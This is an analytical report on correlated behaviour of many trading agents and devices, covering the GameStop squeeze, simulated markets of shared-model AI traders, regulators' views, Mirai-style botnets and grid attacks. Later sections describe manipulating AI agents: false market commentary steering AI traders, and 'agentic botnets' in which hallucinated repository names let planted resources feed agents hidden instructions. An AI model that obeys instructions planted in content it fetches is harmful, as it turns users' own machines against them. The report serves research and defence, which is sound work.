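*An Academic Critique of the SEC's GameStop Report* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) raises further objections. The SEC staff used trading records that began on 24 December 2020 to work out who was short. A fund that sold a million shares short on 10 December and bought them back in late January would not have counted as a short seller. The staff also looked at accounts rather than customers, and one customer can have several accounts.

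The academics also disagree with the SEC staff about options. A dealer who sells the right to buy GameStop shares at a fixed price will usually buy some shares as protection, and more as the price rises. These purchases can push the price up further, which traders call a gamma squeeze. The staff found no evidence of one, partly because dealers were mostly buying this kind of option rather than selling it. The academics reply that the type of option doesn't matter, since other positions can also require a dealer to buy as the price rises. They estimate that such hedging made up a large part of GameStop trading, but concede they can't measure either squeeze without the SEC's confidential data.

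#### Coordination in public

The GameStop buyers also differed from the earlier traders in how they came to act together. The quantitative funds had kept their positions secret, and the insured funds had each followed a formula. The GameStop buyers argued for a plan on a public forum, where short sellers, journalists and regulators could read it. Each buyer was free to ignore the plan or sell early.

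*Squeezing shorts through social news platforms* notes that market rules may not cover the kind of coordination these investors used. Regulators would have even less to object to if agents acted alike because they shared a model, since the agents would need no forum or plan.

### How brokers cut off the buying

Small investors must use a broker to trade on an exchange. The broker's trades go through a clearinghouse, which guarantees that buyers get their shares and sellers get their money. Because a broker might fail before its trades are complete, the clearinghouse requires it to deposit collateral, and requires more when its customers' unfinished trades are large, risky or concentrated in a few stocks.

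The House Financial Services Committee's staff found that the clearinghouse asked Robinhood for $3.7 billion on the morning of 28 January 2021, up from $73 million at the end of December. About $1.3 billion of this covered the possible loss on customers' trades. Another $2.2 billion was a capital premium charge, which rises steeply when a broker's trades are risky compared with its own capital. Robinhood had left this charge out of its forecasts for that week, although the formula was public.

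Robinhood could not pay the premium charge and would have defaulted if the clearinghouse had not waived it. The clearinghouse also waived similar charges for other brokers, and the waivers that day came to $9.7 billion. Robinhood and several other brokers stopped or limited purchases of GameStop and similar shares but still let customers sell. By the next day, the value of GameStop shares held by Robinhood's customers had dropped from $2.6 billion to $1.2 billion. The drop reflects both a lower price and customers' sales, so it doesn't show how many people sold. No one can be sure how long the buying would have lasted without the limits.

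No individual customer had broken a limit, and a cap on each account would have changed little. The clearinghouse's capital premium charge worked because it applied to the combined trades of all of a broker's customers, though it was not designed to control crowds. Bodson (2021), the chief executive of the clearinghouse's parent company, told Congress that the clearinghouse adopted the charge in 2006, after a member firm failed, to discourage brokers from taking on more risk than their capital could support.

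The charge was therefore a powerful but haphazard limit on small traders. The House Financial Services Committee's staff found that the brokers with the most serious cash and operational problems imposed the widest limits, and that the clearinghouse had no detailed written policy on when to waive the charge. Small traders might have kept buying if they had used a richer broker or spread their trades across fifty brokers. The charge could limit them only because every purchase had to go through a firm that would lose its own money if the trade failed, and no such firm stands behind a tax appeal or a complaint about a bank.

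## Simulated markets in which millions of clients share a few models

Nobody yet has data on a market in which millions of AI agents trade for small investors, so researchers have to simulate one. Ross and colleagues put real language models into a simulated market with a single asset. Kohli simulated AI wealth managers that follow fixed rules and hold 20 stocks for their clients. The two studies reach different conclusions about when a shared model makes a market more dangerous, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers built their markets.

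### Seven models and 64 trading decisions

Ross and colleagues first measured how similarly different models trade. They gave seven language models the same 64 scenarios, which differed in the gap between an asset's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

To exclude useful agreement about whether the asset was cheap or expensive, the researchers estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between price and value, subtracted that response, and compared what remained across all 21 pairs of models. Pairs that scored higher on general tests of ability were more alike in what remained. Ability and having the same developer together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs, depending on the test, but having the same developer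 made no significant difference.

The finding about developers rests on only three pairs of models from the same developer, too few to show much either way. The paper lists eight models for these experiments, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so any seven of them include three such pairs. The finding about ability also rests on few models. Each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect all six.

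The remainder includes not only error but also each model's response to trends, volatility and analysts' views. Every model saw this information in the same form, so capable models may agree partly because they respond to it sensibly. Ross and colleagues accept that some of these responses may be well reasoned. Averaging five answers removes much of the randomness, so single agents would probably agree less than these correlations suggest.

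### AI traders in a market with one asset

The researchers then built a market in which AI traders compete with noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The asset's true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 in round 33 and falls to $90 in round 66 of 100. Each AI trader sees recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value, and then chooses how many units to buy or sell. After each round,

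price change = δ × (purchases − sales) / number of traders,

where δ is larger in a thin market, in which small orders move the price more.

Each market used copies of one model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The copies all traded in the same direction, which made prices more accurate. With all three models, the average gap between price and true value shrank steadily as AI traders replaced noise traders. When only AI traders were left, the average gap was about $2.10 with Sonnet, $1.69 with Haiku and $1.33 with Gemini.

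Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively. It traded about 1.51 units for each dollar of mispricing, compared with 1.15 for Sonnet. But aggressive trading only helps while the market is deep enough. Once δ times the units traded per dollar of mispricing exceeds 2, the price overshoots by more each round. δ rises as the market thins, and Gemini would reach that point at a δ of about 1.3 and Sonnet at about 1.7, so Gemini would be the first to destabilise a thin market. Ross and colleagues call the outcome mixed because AI traders reduced the average error but amplified peak instability.

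### When every trader reads the same false commentary

In a further experiment, every AI trader also read eight market comments each round. When the comments were ordinary and pointed in different directions, AI traders still priced the asset better than noise traders did.

The researchers then replaced them with eight comments that all called the displayed fair value 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. This time the pricing error rose with the share of AI traders. When AI traders made up the whole market, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone.

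Every order moved the price towards the true value when the comments were ordinary, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did when the comments were false. An agent that believed the false comments would have valued the asset at $92 to $96 when it was worth $120, and so would have sold at $100.

The shared information caused this failure more than the shared model did. The comments misled models from two developers, so a market that mixed those models would probably have failed too. The comments also contained a direct instruction, so the result partly reflects the models following instructions. Ross and colleagues did not test how people would respond to eight unanimous comments, and their market had no informed trader who could profit by buying the underpriced asset. They ran each condition three times.

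According to the paper's appendix, the agents also agreed for a reason that has little to do with the models. They all began with the same portfolio, so they ran out of cash or units at similar moments and reacted in similar ways. Real clients start with different amounts of cash and holdings, which would weaken this effect.

### How Kohli's market works

Kohli's market contains the shares of 20 large American companies. He created its underlying returns by cutting real daily data from 1990 to 2022 into blocks of about 20 days and joining them in random order. The agents' trades then push prices away from the path these returns imply, and he measures how far. The simulation repeats the following steps each trading day.

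1. **Views.** Each agent forms an expected return for each stock from the common, provider-specific and personal parts in Kohli's formula, plus an expectation that recent returns will continue.
2. **Allocation.** Each client has a long-term target for shares of between 30% and 90% of their money. The agent tilts the portfolio towards the stocks it prefers, but it updates these tilts only when the client talks to it. The chance of a conversation is 10% after a flat day, 25% after a move of one standard deviation and 40% after a move of two.
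3. **Risk check.** This happens every day, whether or not the client talks to the agent. Half of the agents have a volatility target, which makes them sell shares when prices become more volatile. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves the client's shares once the portfolio is 15% below its peak and restores them when the loss has shrunk to 7.5%.
4. **Execution.** The agent places all the resulting trades on the same day.
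5. **Price impact.** Prices move with the square root of the agents' net orders, so four times as much selling causes twice the fall. The effect is stronger in a volatile market, and 5% of the imbalance fades each day.

In this market, investors trade about 0.4% of all shares on an average day. Agents that hold 5% of the market therefore need to sell only 8% of their shares to match a full day's trading. Those sales push prices down by about 1.2% when daily volatility is 1.2%, which is typical here, and by 3% when volatility is 3%.

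Kohli sets each client's volatility target in proportion to the client's holding of shares, so cautious and adventurous clients all start selling at roughly the same time, when the market's annual volatility passes 20%. Drawdown rules trigger sales at more varied points. A client with 90% in shares reaches a 15% loss when the market has fallen by about 17%, while a client with 60% in shares reaches it only after a fall of 25%.

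### Losses in the worst one per cent of cases

Kohli mainly measures how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down over five days, and reports the fall that is exceeded only 1% of the time. When agents hold 1% of the market, this tail loss is 62 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). It rises to 141 at a 5% share and 216 at a 15% share. A fifteenfold increase in the agents' share thus raises the loss about three and a half times, close to what the square-root rule predicts.

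These levels are rough, because in another set of runs, apparently with the same settings, the figure for a 5% share was 195. The levels would also be hard to notice in advance, because in one simulated decade annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% with agents holding 15% of the market.

To separate the effect of speed from that of the advice itself, Kohli compared the AI agents with an older kind of automated adviser that gives the same advice but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. Tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with the AI agents, though the uncertainty is wide (1.82 ± 0.79 at a 5% share). Model sharing doesn't explain any of the difference, because both kinds of adviser shared models to the same extent.

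He also replayed seven real market declines with simulated agents added. The table gives the results when agents hold 10% of the market. The last column includes the three remedies that worked best in his other tests.

| Episode | Fall without agents | Change caused by agents (basis points) | Change with remedies (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 hedge fund crisis | 25.3% | +253 | +67 |
| 2000–01 dot-com crash | 26.3% | +109 | −38 |
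| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | −148 | −111 |
| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | +178 | +31 |
| 2018 volatility shocks | 23.2% | +88 | +6 |
| 2020 pandemic crash | 39.7% | +858 | +252 |
| 2022 decline | 17.8% | −15 | −15 |

In 2020 the extra 858 basis points would have turned a fall of about 40% into one of about 48%. The agents did the most harm in sudden crashes. During the long decline of 2008, they at times pushed prices down by as much as 604 basis points. But they had sold early and began buying again before the market reached its lowest point, so the final fall was slightly smaller than it would have been without them.

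The 2020 figure probably overstates what new agents would add. Kohli notes that up to $2 trillion was already under some form of volatility management, which means selling when prices become volatile. The real prices of March 2020 presumably reflect some of that selling, and the replay adds the agents' sales on top. If clients moved money to AI agents from funds that followed such rules, total automatic selling might hardly change.

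### Why concentration did not increase market-wide selling

In Kohli's simulations, tail losses barely changed and, if anything, fell as clients went from fully independent views to sharing a single provider. This is surprising because the agents' views behave like those of about two independent investors. In runs where agents acted more strongly on their views, the tail loss was 205 basis points with independent views and 144 with a single provider.

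His explanation is that views mostly move money between stocks. An agent that prefers one company to another buys the first and sells the second, which adds almost nothing to total selling. The market falls when agents move from shares to cash, and in this model that happens mainly because of the automatic selling rules.

The square-root rule explains why concentration can even reduce the fall. Suppose the selling rules trigger the sale of one unit of each of two stocks. With no other orders, both stocks and their average fall by 1. Now suppose a shared view has already led agents to buy four units of the first stock and sell four of the second. After the automatic sales, net purchases of the first are three units and net sales of the second are five. The first stock rises by √3, or 1.73, the second falls by √5, or 2.24, and their average falls by only 0.25. When Kohli made price changes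 proportional to orders instead, most of this reduction disappeared.

The variance formula still applies to each stock separately. When agents acted more strongly on their views, the largest moves in single stocks grew from 390 to 485 basis points, while the market-wide loss stayed about the same. A shared model could therefore contribute to a surge in one company's shares like GameStop's, though that surge had other causes.

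The two studies differ mainly in how many assets their agents can trade. Ross and colleagues' traders have only one, so a shared pessimistic view always leads to net selling. Kohli's agents can usually act on a view by switching stocks, and he keeps their tilts small. If a popular model rated shares in general as overpriced and recommended cash to ten million people, his market would behave more like the one-asset market. Which case is more realistic depends on what people ask their agents, and neither study has evidence on that.

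### When one provider fails

Kohli tested a shared pessimistic error by making agents' expected returns too low for five days, as might happen if an attacker planted false information in a source they use. When the error affected only the dominant consumer provider, which served about 80% of the agents, the market fell by up to 105 basis points more than it would have otherwise. The extra fall was 67 basis points when the error hit the largest enterprise provider, which served 40%, and 19 when it hit one of ten equal providers. Kohli concludes that concentration multiplies the damage from a single provider's failure by about 5.7.

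Concentration made almost no difference when the same error reached every provider. The fall was 122 basis points with today's consumer market shares and 128 with ten equal providers. The false commentary in Ross and colleagues' market was this kind of error, because every agent read it.

The factor of 5.7 compares single failures and leaves out how often they happen. If every provider is equally likely to fail, a market with ten equal providers has ten chances of a 19-point fall, or 190 points in total if each fails once. One failure of the dominant provider causes a 105-point fall. Spreading clients across providers therefore makes failures smaller but more frequent. This doesn't reduce the total, but it is still an improvement if the market can easily absorb a 19-point fall and has trouble with a 105-point one, as the feedback in earlier crashes suggests.

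### The remedies Kohli tested

Kohli tested six remedies with agents holding 5% of the market. He ran each on the same price histories, clients and views as the baseline, so that luck would affect both equally. He also estimated the effect on clients' welfare, measured as the certain yearly return that a client would accept in place of the risky one. The table gives one version of each remedy, with 95% confidence intervals.

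| Remedy | Change in tail loss | Change in client welfare (basis points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% ± 5 | +3 ± 22 |
| More personal views (share raised from 0.4 to 0.8) | +6% ± 3 | +41 ± 13 |
| Random noise in each agent's views | +12% ± 4 | −226 ± 26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | +40 ± 13 |
| Varied settings for the selling rules | −52% ± 6 | −2 ± 28 |
| Cap on agents' trading when it is heavy | −35% ± 4 | 0 ± 21 |
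| Spread trades, varied settings and cap together | −63% ± 4 | +36 ± 34 |

Making agents' views more diverse did not usefully reduce market-wide selling. Adding random noise was harmful because it made agents trade far more, at their clients' cost. Changing how and when agents sell worked much better. Combining three such changes cut tail losses by 63%, and adding ten equal providers and more personal views brought no further reduction. One of the three, the cap, was active on about 15% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when Kohli combined it with the other two, because agents then rarely traded enough to trigger it.

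The best remedy depends on the selling rule. With volatility targets, varying the settings cut the loss by 65%. Slower trading cut it by only 19%, because all the agents were still responding to the same volatile market. With drawdown rules, slower trading cut the loss by 34%, because it reduced the price falls that would have triggered other clients' rules. Varying the settings had no clear effect, probably because drawdown rules already trigger at different times.

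Varied settings help so much partly because of how Kohli built the market. He gave half of the agents volatility targets that trigger at almost the same moment, and varying the settings removes that uniformity. The benefit would be smaller if real products already use many different settings. But if one popular app gives every client the same default, the simulation may be close to reality. The app's owner could then fix the problem without changing its AI provider, a position similar to that of portfolio insurance vendors in 1987.

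Kohli also recommends using a variety of models to reduce crowding in individual stocks, but his results give this little support. Switching to ten equal providers had no clear effect on crowding in the baseline and reduced it by about 5% when agents held strong views. Making advice more personal reduced crowding by 10% in the baseline and 15% when agents held strong views.

The null result for provider diversity also conflicts with Nagaraj and Lee's advice to limit dependence on any single foundation model. They argue that monitoring and later intervention cannot remove the shared risk, but their strongest results concern irreversible harm and assume that a review cannot stop the harmful action in time. Kohli's remedies apply to sales, which a platform can delay and clients can reverse by buying back. If an attacker used one provider's agents to transfer clients' savings abroad, the harm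 would be closer to the kind Nagaraj and Lee consider, and Kohli's results on single failures also favour having more providers in that case.

### How far the simulations apply to real clients

Kohli's finding that the combined remedies reduced tail losses by 63% changed little when he varied his assumptions. Across 14 variations, including different price impact, market turnover and numbers of agents, the reduction ranged from 59% to 70%. The effect on clients varied more, from a loss of 103 basis points a year to a gain of 273, and he could not distinguish any of these results from zero.

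All 14 variations come from one author's model, though. Kohli chose the share of agents with selling rules himself, and he gives no survey of how many AI products have them. If few do, his central result would shrink, since those rules cause most of the market-wide selling. Other investors appear only through the price-impact formula, so none of them buy bargains after a fall, which would soften it, or sell ahead of the agents, as traders did with the insured funds in 1987.

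The square-root rule also limits how much selling can trigger further selling, because each extra sale moves the price less than the one before. When Kohli made price changes proportional to sales and gave every agent a selling rule, the tail loss was 308 basis points at a 5% share and 1,052 at a 20% share.

The two studies are not independent evidence, because Kohli took the correlation between different providers' views from Ross and colleagues' panel of seven models. Any error in that estimate therefore affects his results. Kohli's agents follow formulas, while Ross and colleagues used real language models, but their traders had no clients. Neither study included a person who could overrule an agent, ignore it or withdraw the money. Kohli acknowledges that large-scale data on agents' trading do not yet exist.

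### What financial supervisors have said

Supervisors began discussing these risks before either study appeared. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) set out the view of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole. The committee named four areas of concern: decisions by banks and insurers, trading in financial markets, reliance on AI providers, and cyberattacks.

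A year later, the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reported little evidence so far that firms used advanced AI in core trading or investment, partly because they found it too hard to interpret and predict. The committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly. It also noted that firms deciding whether to use agents might not take account of the harm to everyone else, such as a market more prone to sharp movements. Kohli's volatility targets are an example, because each one protects its client but their combined effect is harmful.

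In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden wrote that the Bank was working with other countries on simulations to learn when AI trading agents might herd (all buy or sell together).

In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a project of this kind with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In *Project Logos* (2026), language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. According to a summary, the project's aims include comparing these models with rule-based agents and finding out what makes agents act alike. The comparison could help show whether Kohli's formulas are a fair substitute for real models.

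In *Agents of change*, a speech later that month, Breeden (2026) warned that agents which respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. She also said financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described this as a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

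The warnings continued in November. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, thinks AI traders could also collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites recent incidents as evidence that both single agents and the interactions between many of them are difficult to control. It adds that advances in AI are deepening the links between financial firms through common technologies and providers. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information.

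Britain already has a legal tool for failures at a shared provider. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain that the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. A designated company must assess its risks each year, test how it would handle failures and take part in incident exercises. Reed and colleagues expect all the major model developers to become candidates for designation once financial firms rely on them, though foreign governments may object. The Treasury had not designated any suppliers as of Breeden's April letter.

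Designation addresses the failure of one provider, the case in which Kohli found that concentration matters. It would do little about selling rules, which belong to the investment platform rather than the model developer. For those, Kohli proposes a warning index that supervisors could calculate from the agents' total trades, public prices and an estimate of price impact. He tested it on 240 simulated markets, using the first half of each to predict tail losses in the second. In markets held out for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in losses, the agents' share of the market 23%, and the concentration of providers none. All 240 markets follow Kohli's own assumptions about how prices move, so the index still needs a test on real trades.

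Supervisors would first have to collect those trades. Reed and colleagues quote a 2026 review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which suggests that records of agents' actions could help the regulator detect patterns across the system. The authority's joint survey with the Bank of England covers AI use by regulated firms, so it would presumably miss a household whose agent trades through an ordinary brokerage account.

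## Botnets: many small machines under one command

Nobody chose the combined behavior of the traders in the crashes and simulated markets described so far, but a botnet has an operator who directs it. It is a network of hijacked devices that carry out the operator's commands, usually without their owners' knowledge. Botnets are the clearest case of small resources adding up to large power. An internet-connected camera may have only a modest connection, but an operator can use hundreds of thousands of such connections to attack a single target.

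The operator of a botnet directs all of its combined bandwidth or computing time, whereas nobody directs the $200 million of ten million separate users.

Operators often use botnets for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a website or network so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. Cloudflare (2026) estimates that 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm a server or website, and that a thousand times as much can knock most unprotected data centres offline. If each hijacked camera can send 2 megabits per second without exceeding the limit on its owner's connection, 50 cameras could overwhelm a server or website, and 50,000 could knock most unprotected data centres offline.

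### Mirai in 2016

Mirai was a malicious program that spread among cameras, video recorders and home routers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs seven months of its activity from decoy devices, traffic to unused internet addresses, and the records of companies it attacked. Mirai got into devices by trying a list of 62 factory-set usernames and passwords, which many owners had never changed.

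| Time | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| First 10 minutes, 1 August 2016 | 11,000 |
| First 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 |
| End of November 2016 (brief peak) | 600,000 |
| End of February 2017 | about 100,000 |

Mirai's best-known attacks came before its peak. In September 2016, it flooded the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with traffic. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that the attack reached 623 gigabits per second and that the company protecting the site withdrew. If every infected device took part, each sent only 2 or 3 megabits per second, roughly what a video call uses.

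On 21 October 2016 Mirai attacked Dyn, a company whose servers translated the names of some websites into the numerical addresses computers need to connect to them. Many people could not reach sites that relied on Dyn, even though the sites themselves were working. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, the attack brought the internet close to a standstill for many users on the American East Coast.

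Dyn gave the researchers a list of 107,500 internet addresses associated with the attack, about half the botnet's usual size or less. The attack still disrupted far more people than the one on Krebs, because so many websites depended on Dyn.

Some of the larger figures reported for Mirai can overstate its size. Antonakakis and colleagues saw its traffic come from 55.4 million internet addresses over the seven months, more than 90 times the peak number of infected devices. Internet providers often give household devices new addresses, so one camera can be counted many times. Counting AI agents from their network traffic could run into the same problem.

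The peak of 600,000 also overstates what any one operator could command. Mirai's code appeared on a public forum at the end of September 2016, and rival operators began running their own versions. The researchers identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, though they couldn't link each group to a distinct operator. The group that attacked Dyn was separate from the one that had attacked Krebs. The versions competed for the same devices, and each shut down competing versions on those it infected. Operators couldn't use devices that their rivals controlled, so the full set of infected devices was never available for one purpose.

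### Default passwords as a shared weakness

The owners of the infected devices had little in common. When Mirai attacked Krebs, about 41.5% of infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, and the rest were scattered across the world. But the devices accepted logins from the same short list, so an attacker could take them all over the same way. Copies of a foundation model could share a weakness too, since an instruction that misleads one copy has a good chance of misleading others.

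Antonakakis and colleagues traced the passwords in different versions of Mirai to 84 devices or manufacturers. This variety gave owners little protection, because many manufacturers had made the same mistake. Language models from different developers also give some of the same wrong answers, so spreading users across several providers might likewise fail to protect them.

Without an attacker, a camera in Bogotá and a camera in Hanoi would have recorded different streets and sent their video to different people, even though both had default passwords. The passwords gave the operator access, and the operator's commands made the devices act together. Machines whose behavior is almost uncorrelated in normal use can therefore still act as one when someone takes control of them. Kohli's method of estimating the effective number from a crowd's combined trades would not reveal this danger until the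 day of the attack.

Mirai shrank mainly where companies acted on their customers' behalf. After a new version caused an outage among Deutsche Telekom's customers in November 2016, the company soon patched their routers. Infections on Telefónica's network in Colombia fell by 98.5% between September and February, which suggests that the operator stepped in. Many other devices had no practical way to receive a security update, and an owner whose camera still works has little reason to check whether it is attacking someone.

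### The largest attack on record

The largest publicly disclosed DDoS attack reached 31.4 terabits per second in late 2025, about 50 times the traffic that hit Krebs. Cloudflare reported it in its *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*, and its two reports on the first nine months of 2026 mention nothing larger. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare mitigates record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack in Q4 2025* links the attack to Aisuru-Kimwolf, a botnet of mostly Android TV devices.

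Cloudflare's *Famous DDoS attacks* estimates that Aisuru had between 1 million and 4 million infected devices. If all of them took part in the record attack, each sent roughly 8 to 31 megabits per second on average. Attacks therefore seem to have grown since Mirai through both more devices and faster connections. The weakness these botnets exploit had hardly changed in nine years. TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected* says the botnet relied on consumer devices with weak passwords or outdated software.

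The record attack did much less damage than Mirai's. TechRadar reports that Cloudflare blocked it without major disruption. In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare (2026) says its network can carry 500 terabits per second, 16 times the size of the record attack. A botnet's power thus depends on the defender's capacity, and few website owners could build a network that large themselves. Many rely on the same large companies for protection, and Cloudflare alone serves more than 20% of the web.

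Defences also have to be automatic. Cloudflare has seen record-breaking attacks that lasted only 35 seconds, too short for a person to read an alert and respond.

#### Police action and attacks for hire

Law enforcement agencies dismantled four of the largest botnets in early 2026, including Aisuru and Kimwolf. Cloudflare counted 251 attacks above one terabit per second in the third quarter, down from 805 in the second, and suggests that the police action may explain the drop. The timing fits only loosely, because the number had first risen sixfold from 130 in the first quarter. New botnets have also appeared. Ten years after the original Mirai botnet, Cloudflare still classed 46.5% of the network attack traffic it blocked in the third quarter, by volume, as Mirai.

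Some botnet operators rent out their networks, so someone with a small budget can buy brief control over many other people's devices. An international police operation in 2026 targeted more than 75,000 users of such services. Renting a botnet is a clear case of steering, because the customer chooses the target but contributes almost none of the capacity.

### Household devices and the power grid

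Internet attacks depend heavily on total traffic. An attack on an electricity grid would depend more on timing, since a grid must match supply and demand from moment to moment. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 or 60 hertz. Automatic controls respond within seconds by increasing the generators' power. If the frequency falls too far before these controls can respond, protective equipment disconnects the generators to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse.

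Grid operators plan for this by forecasting demand, and their forecasts work partly because households act separately. Suppose 210,000 air conditioners each use one kilowatt and each independently runs half of the time. Their total demand averages 105 megawatts and typically stays within about 0.23 megawatts of that. If all of them are off and someone switches them on together, demand jumps by 210 megawatts at once. (A common price signal could also make many home agents switch appliances on together, with no attacker involved.)

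*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated attacks on power grids by someone controlling many air conditioners, heaters and other powerful appliances. The first simulation used a simplified model of the grid in western North America, with three generators and 315 megawatts of demand. A sudden 30% rise in demand made the frequency fall so far that every generator disconnected, and the whole grid shut down in less than ten seconds. To cause that rise, an attacker would need about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters.

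Another simulation used a detailed model of the Polish grid at its peak in summer 2008. Demand rose by 1%, which the generators could supply, but the extra power overloaded some transmission lines. When those lines shut off, their power shifted to others and overloaded them too. In total, 263 lines failed and 86% of demand went unmet. The attack would take 210,000 air conditioners, equal to 1.5% of the number of Polish households.

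The two results show that the size of an attack is a poor guide to its damage. In percentage terms, the Polish increase was 30 times smaller than the one in the other simulation, yet most of the country lost power because some lines had little spare capacity. Soltan and colleagues stress that the outcome depends heavily on the state of the grid at the time, so the same increase on another day might do nothing.

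#### The reply from Huang, Cardenas and Baldick

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick argued in a 2019 reply, "Not everything is dark and gloomy...", that a grid's own protections would contain most of the damage (cited in Shekari 2020, *IoT Skimmer*).

One such protection is load shedding, which deliberately cuts power to some customers when the grid is in trouble so that the rest keep theirs. Losing power in a few districts for several hours is harmful, but far less harmful than losing it across a whole country.

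Soltan and colleagues partly allow for this. They write that an attack at peak hours might cause outages in several parts of a grid if the operator handles it well, and a large blackout if not. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well the protections would work, and simplified models are a weak basis for settling it. Soltan and colleagues tested the effects on frequency with a model of a tiny grid because they knew of no large, realistic one that academics could use for this.

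*Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* (2019), a follow-up paper by Soltan and colleagues, presents two methods for dividing power production among generators so that no line overloads after a sudden change in demand. On a standard test model of the New England grid, the methods protected the lines against changes of up to 8%. One raised the cost of generation by at most 2%, and the other by at most 6%. This result is closer to the reply's position, since it suggests that operators who plan for such attacks can protect their lines fairly cheaply.

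Later researchers still treat the threat as serious. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids under COVID-19 Low-Inertia Conditions* (2022) cites findings that such attacks can cause generators to disconnect and failures to spread. *Integrated Cyber-Physical Resiliency for Power Grids under IoT-Enabled Dynamic Botnet Attacks* (2024) lists load shedding among the severe outcomes, while the 2019 reply would count it as a protection working as intended.

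The simulations also assume that the attacker already controls the appliances, which may be the hardest part. The appliances must all be in the grid's region, whereas devices anywhere in the world can be used to attack a website. When Mirai attacked Krebs, Brazil had the most infected devices of any country, about 49,000. Most of the devices the researchers could identify were cameras, video recorders and routers, which use little electricity. The Polish scenario needs more than four times as many devices as Brazil had, in a smaller country, and each would have to control something as powerful as an air conditioner.

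An attacker might also want to make money rather than cause a blackout. In one of Soltan and colleagues' simulations, a 5% rise in demand at peak hours raised the cost of generating power by 20%, because the operator had to pay for expensive reserve generators. The owner of those generators would profit. No household would have to use an unusual amount of electricity, and the operator might mistake the extra demand for ordinary use on a hot afternoon.

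### Agentic botnets

AI agents could give attackers a new way to build botnets, because many agents can run programs on their users' computers. Spira, Cohen and colleagues reported in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026) that different models often invent the same false names for online resources. An attacker who plants a resource under one of these names could therefore reach the agents of many unconnected users, even if those users chose different models.

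The researchers asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the locations of 15 popular software repositories (online folders that hold a project's code), repeating each question 100 times per model. The models gave a wrong location 92% of the time for the ten recent repositories and 0.9% of the time for the five older ones, which had probably appeared in their training data. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent repository, the model never gave the right location.

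Random sampling cannot reduce these errors, because a model that has never seen a project's location cannot recall it by trying again. Every copy is therefore likely to fail on the same request. A million users who ask for the same new project would face much the same risk, although their agents might not all invent the same name.

An attacker could exploit far fewer than 92% of the answers, because only 27% of those about recent repositories gave a name that an outsider could have claimed. For any one repository, the most common false name across all six models made up 9% to 35% of the wrong answers. The models' mistakes overlapped enough to be useful to an attacker but were far from identical.

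The product that runs the model can also prevent most of the errors. One coding assistant gave the right location 93.4% of the time when it searched the web before answering, but was wrong 99.1% of the time when it didn't. Two people whose agents use the same model may therefore face very different risks. A user who supplies the full location avoids the problem.

#### Success rates in nine products

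Spira and colleagues then tested nine products on their own machines. They counted a test as successful when the agent fetched a planted resource and carried out the instructions hidden in it.

| Type of product | Products | Trials for each setup | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | 6 | 20 | 20%–65% |
| Personal assistants | 3 | 10 | 40%–100% |

So few trials leave a lot of uncertainty. With 4 successes in 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Even 10 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 70%. The coding assistant trials also all used the same repository, so the rates might be quite different in other repositories.

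The personal assistants started each trial with default settings, no memory of earlier conversations and nothing specific to a user. Real users' agents differ more from one another, and the study doesn't show whether those differences would protect anyone. Developers have released newer models since the tests.

For ethical reasons, the researchers put only harmless copies on public platforms and tested the harmful versions privately, so their results don't account for any screening the platforms would have done. ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons to personal assistants, replied that its automated reviews block malicious releases. Spira and colleagues respond that other researchers have easily bypassed such checks, and cite a study that found 824 malicious add-ons on ClawHub.

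A successful attack also doesn't always give the attacker control of the user's whole computer. Every trial against NanoClaw succeeded, but its developers replied that the product runs each agent in an isolated environment and that nothing in the tests escaped from it.

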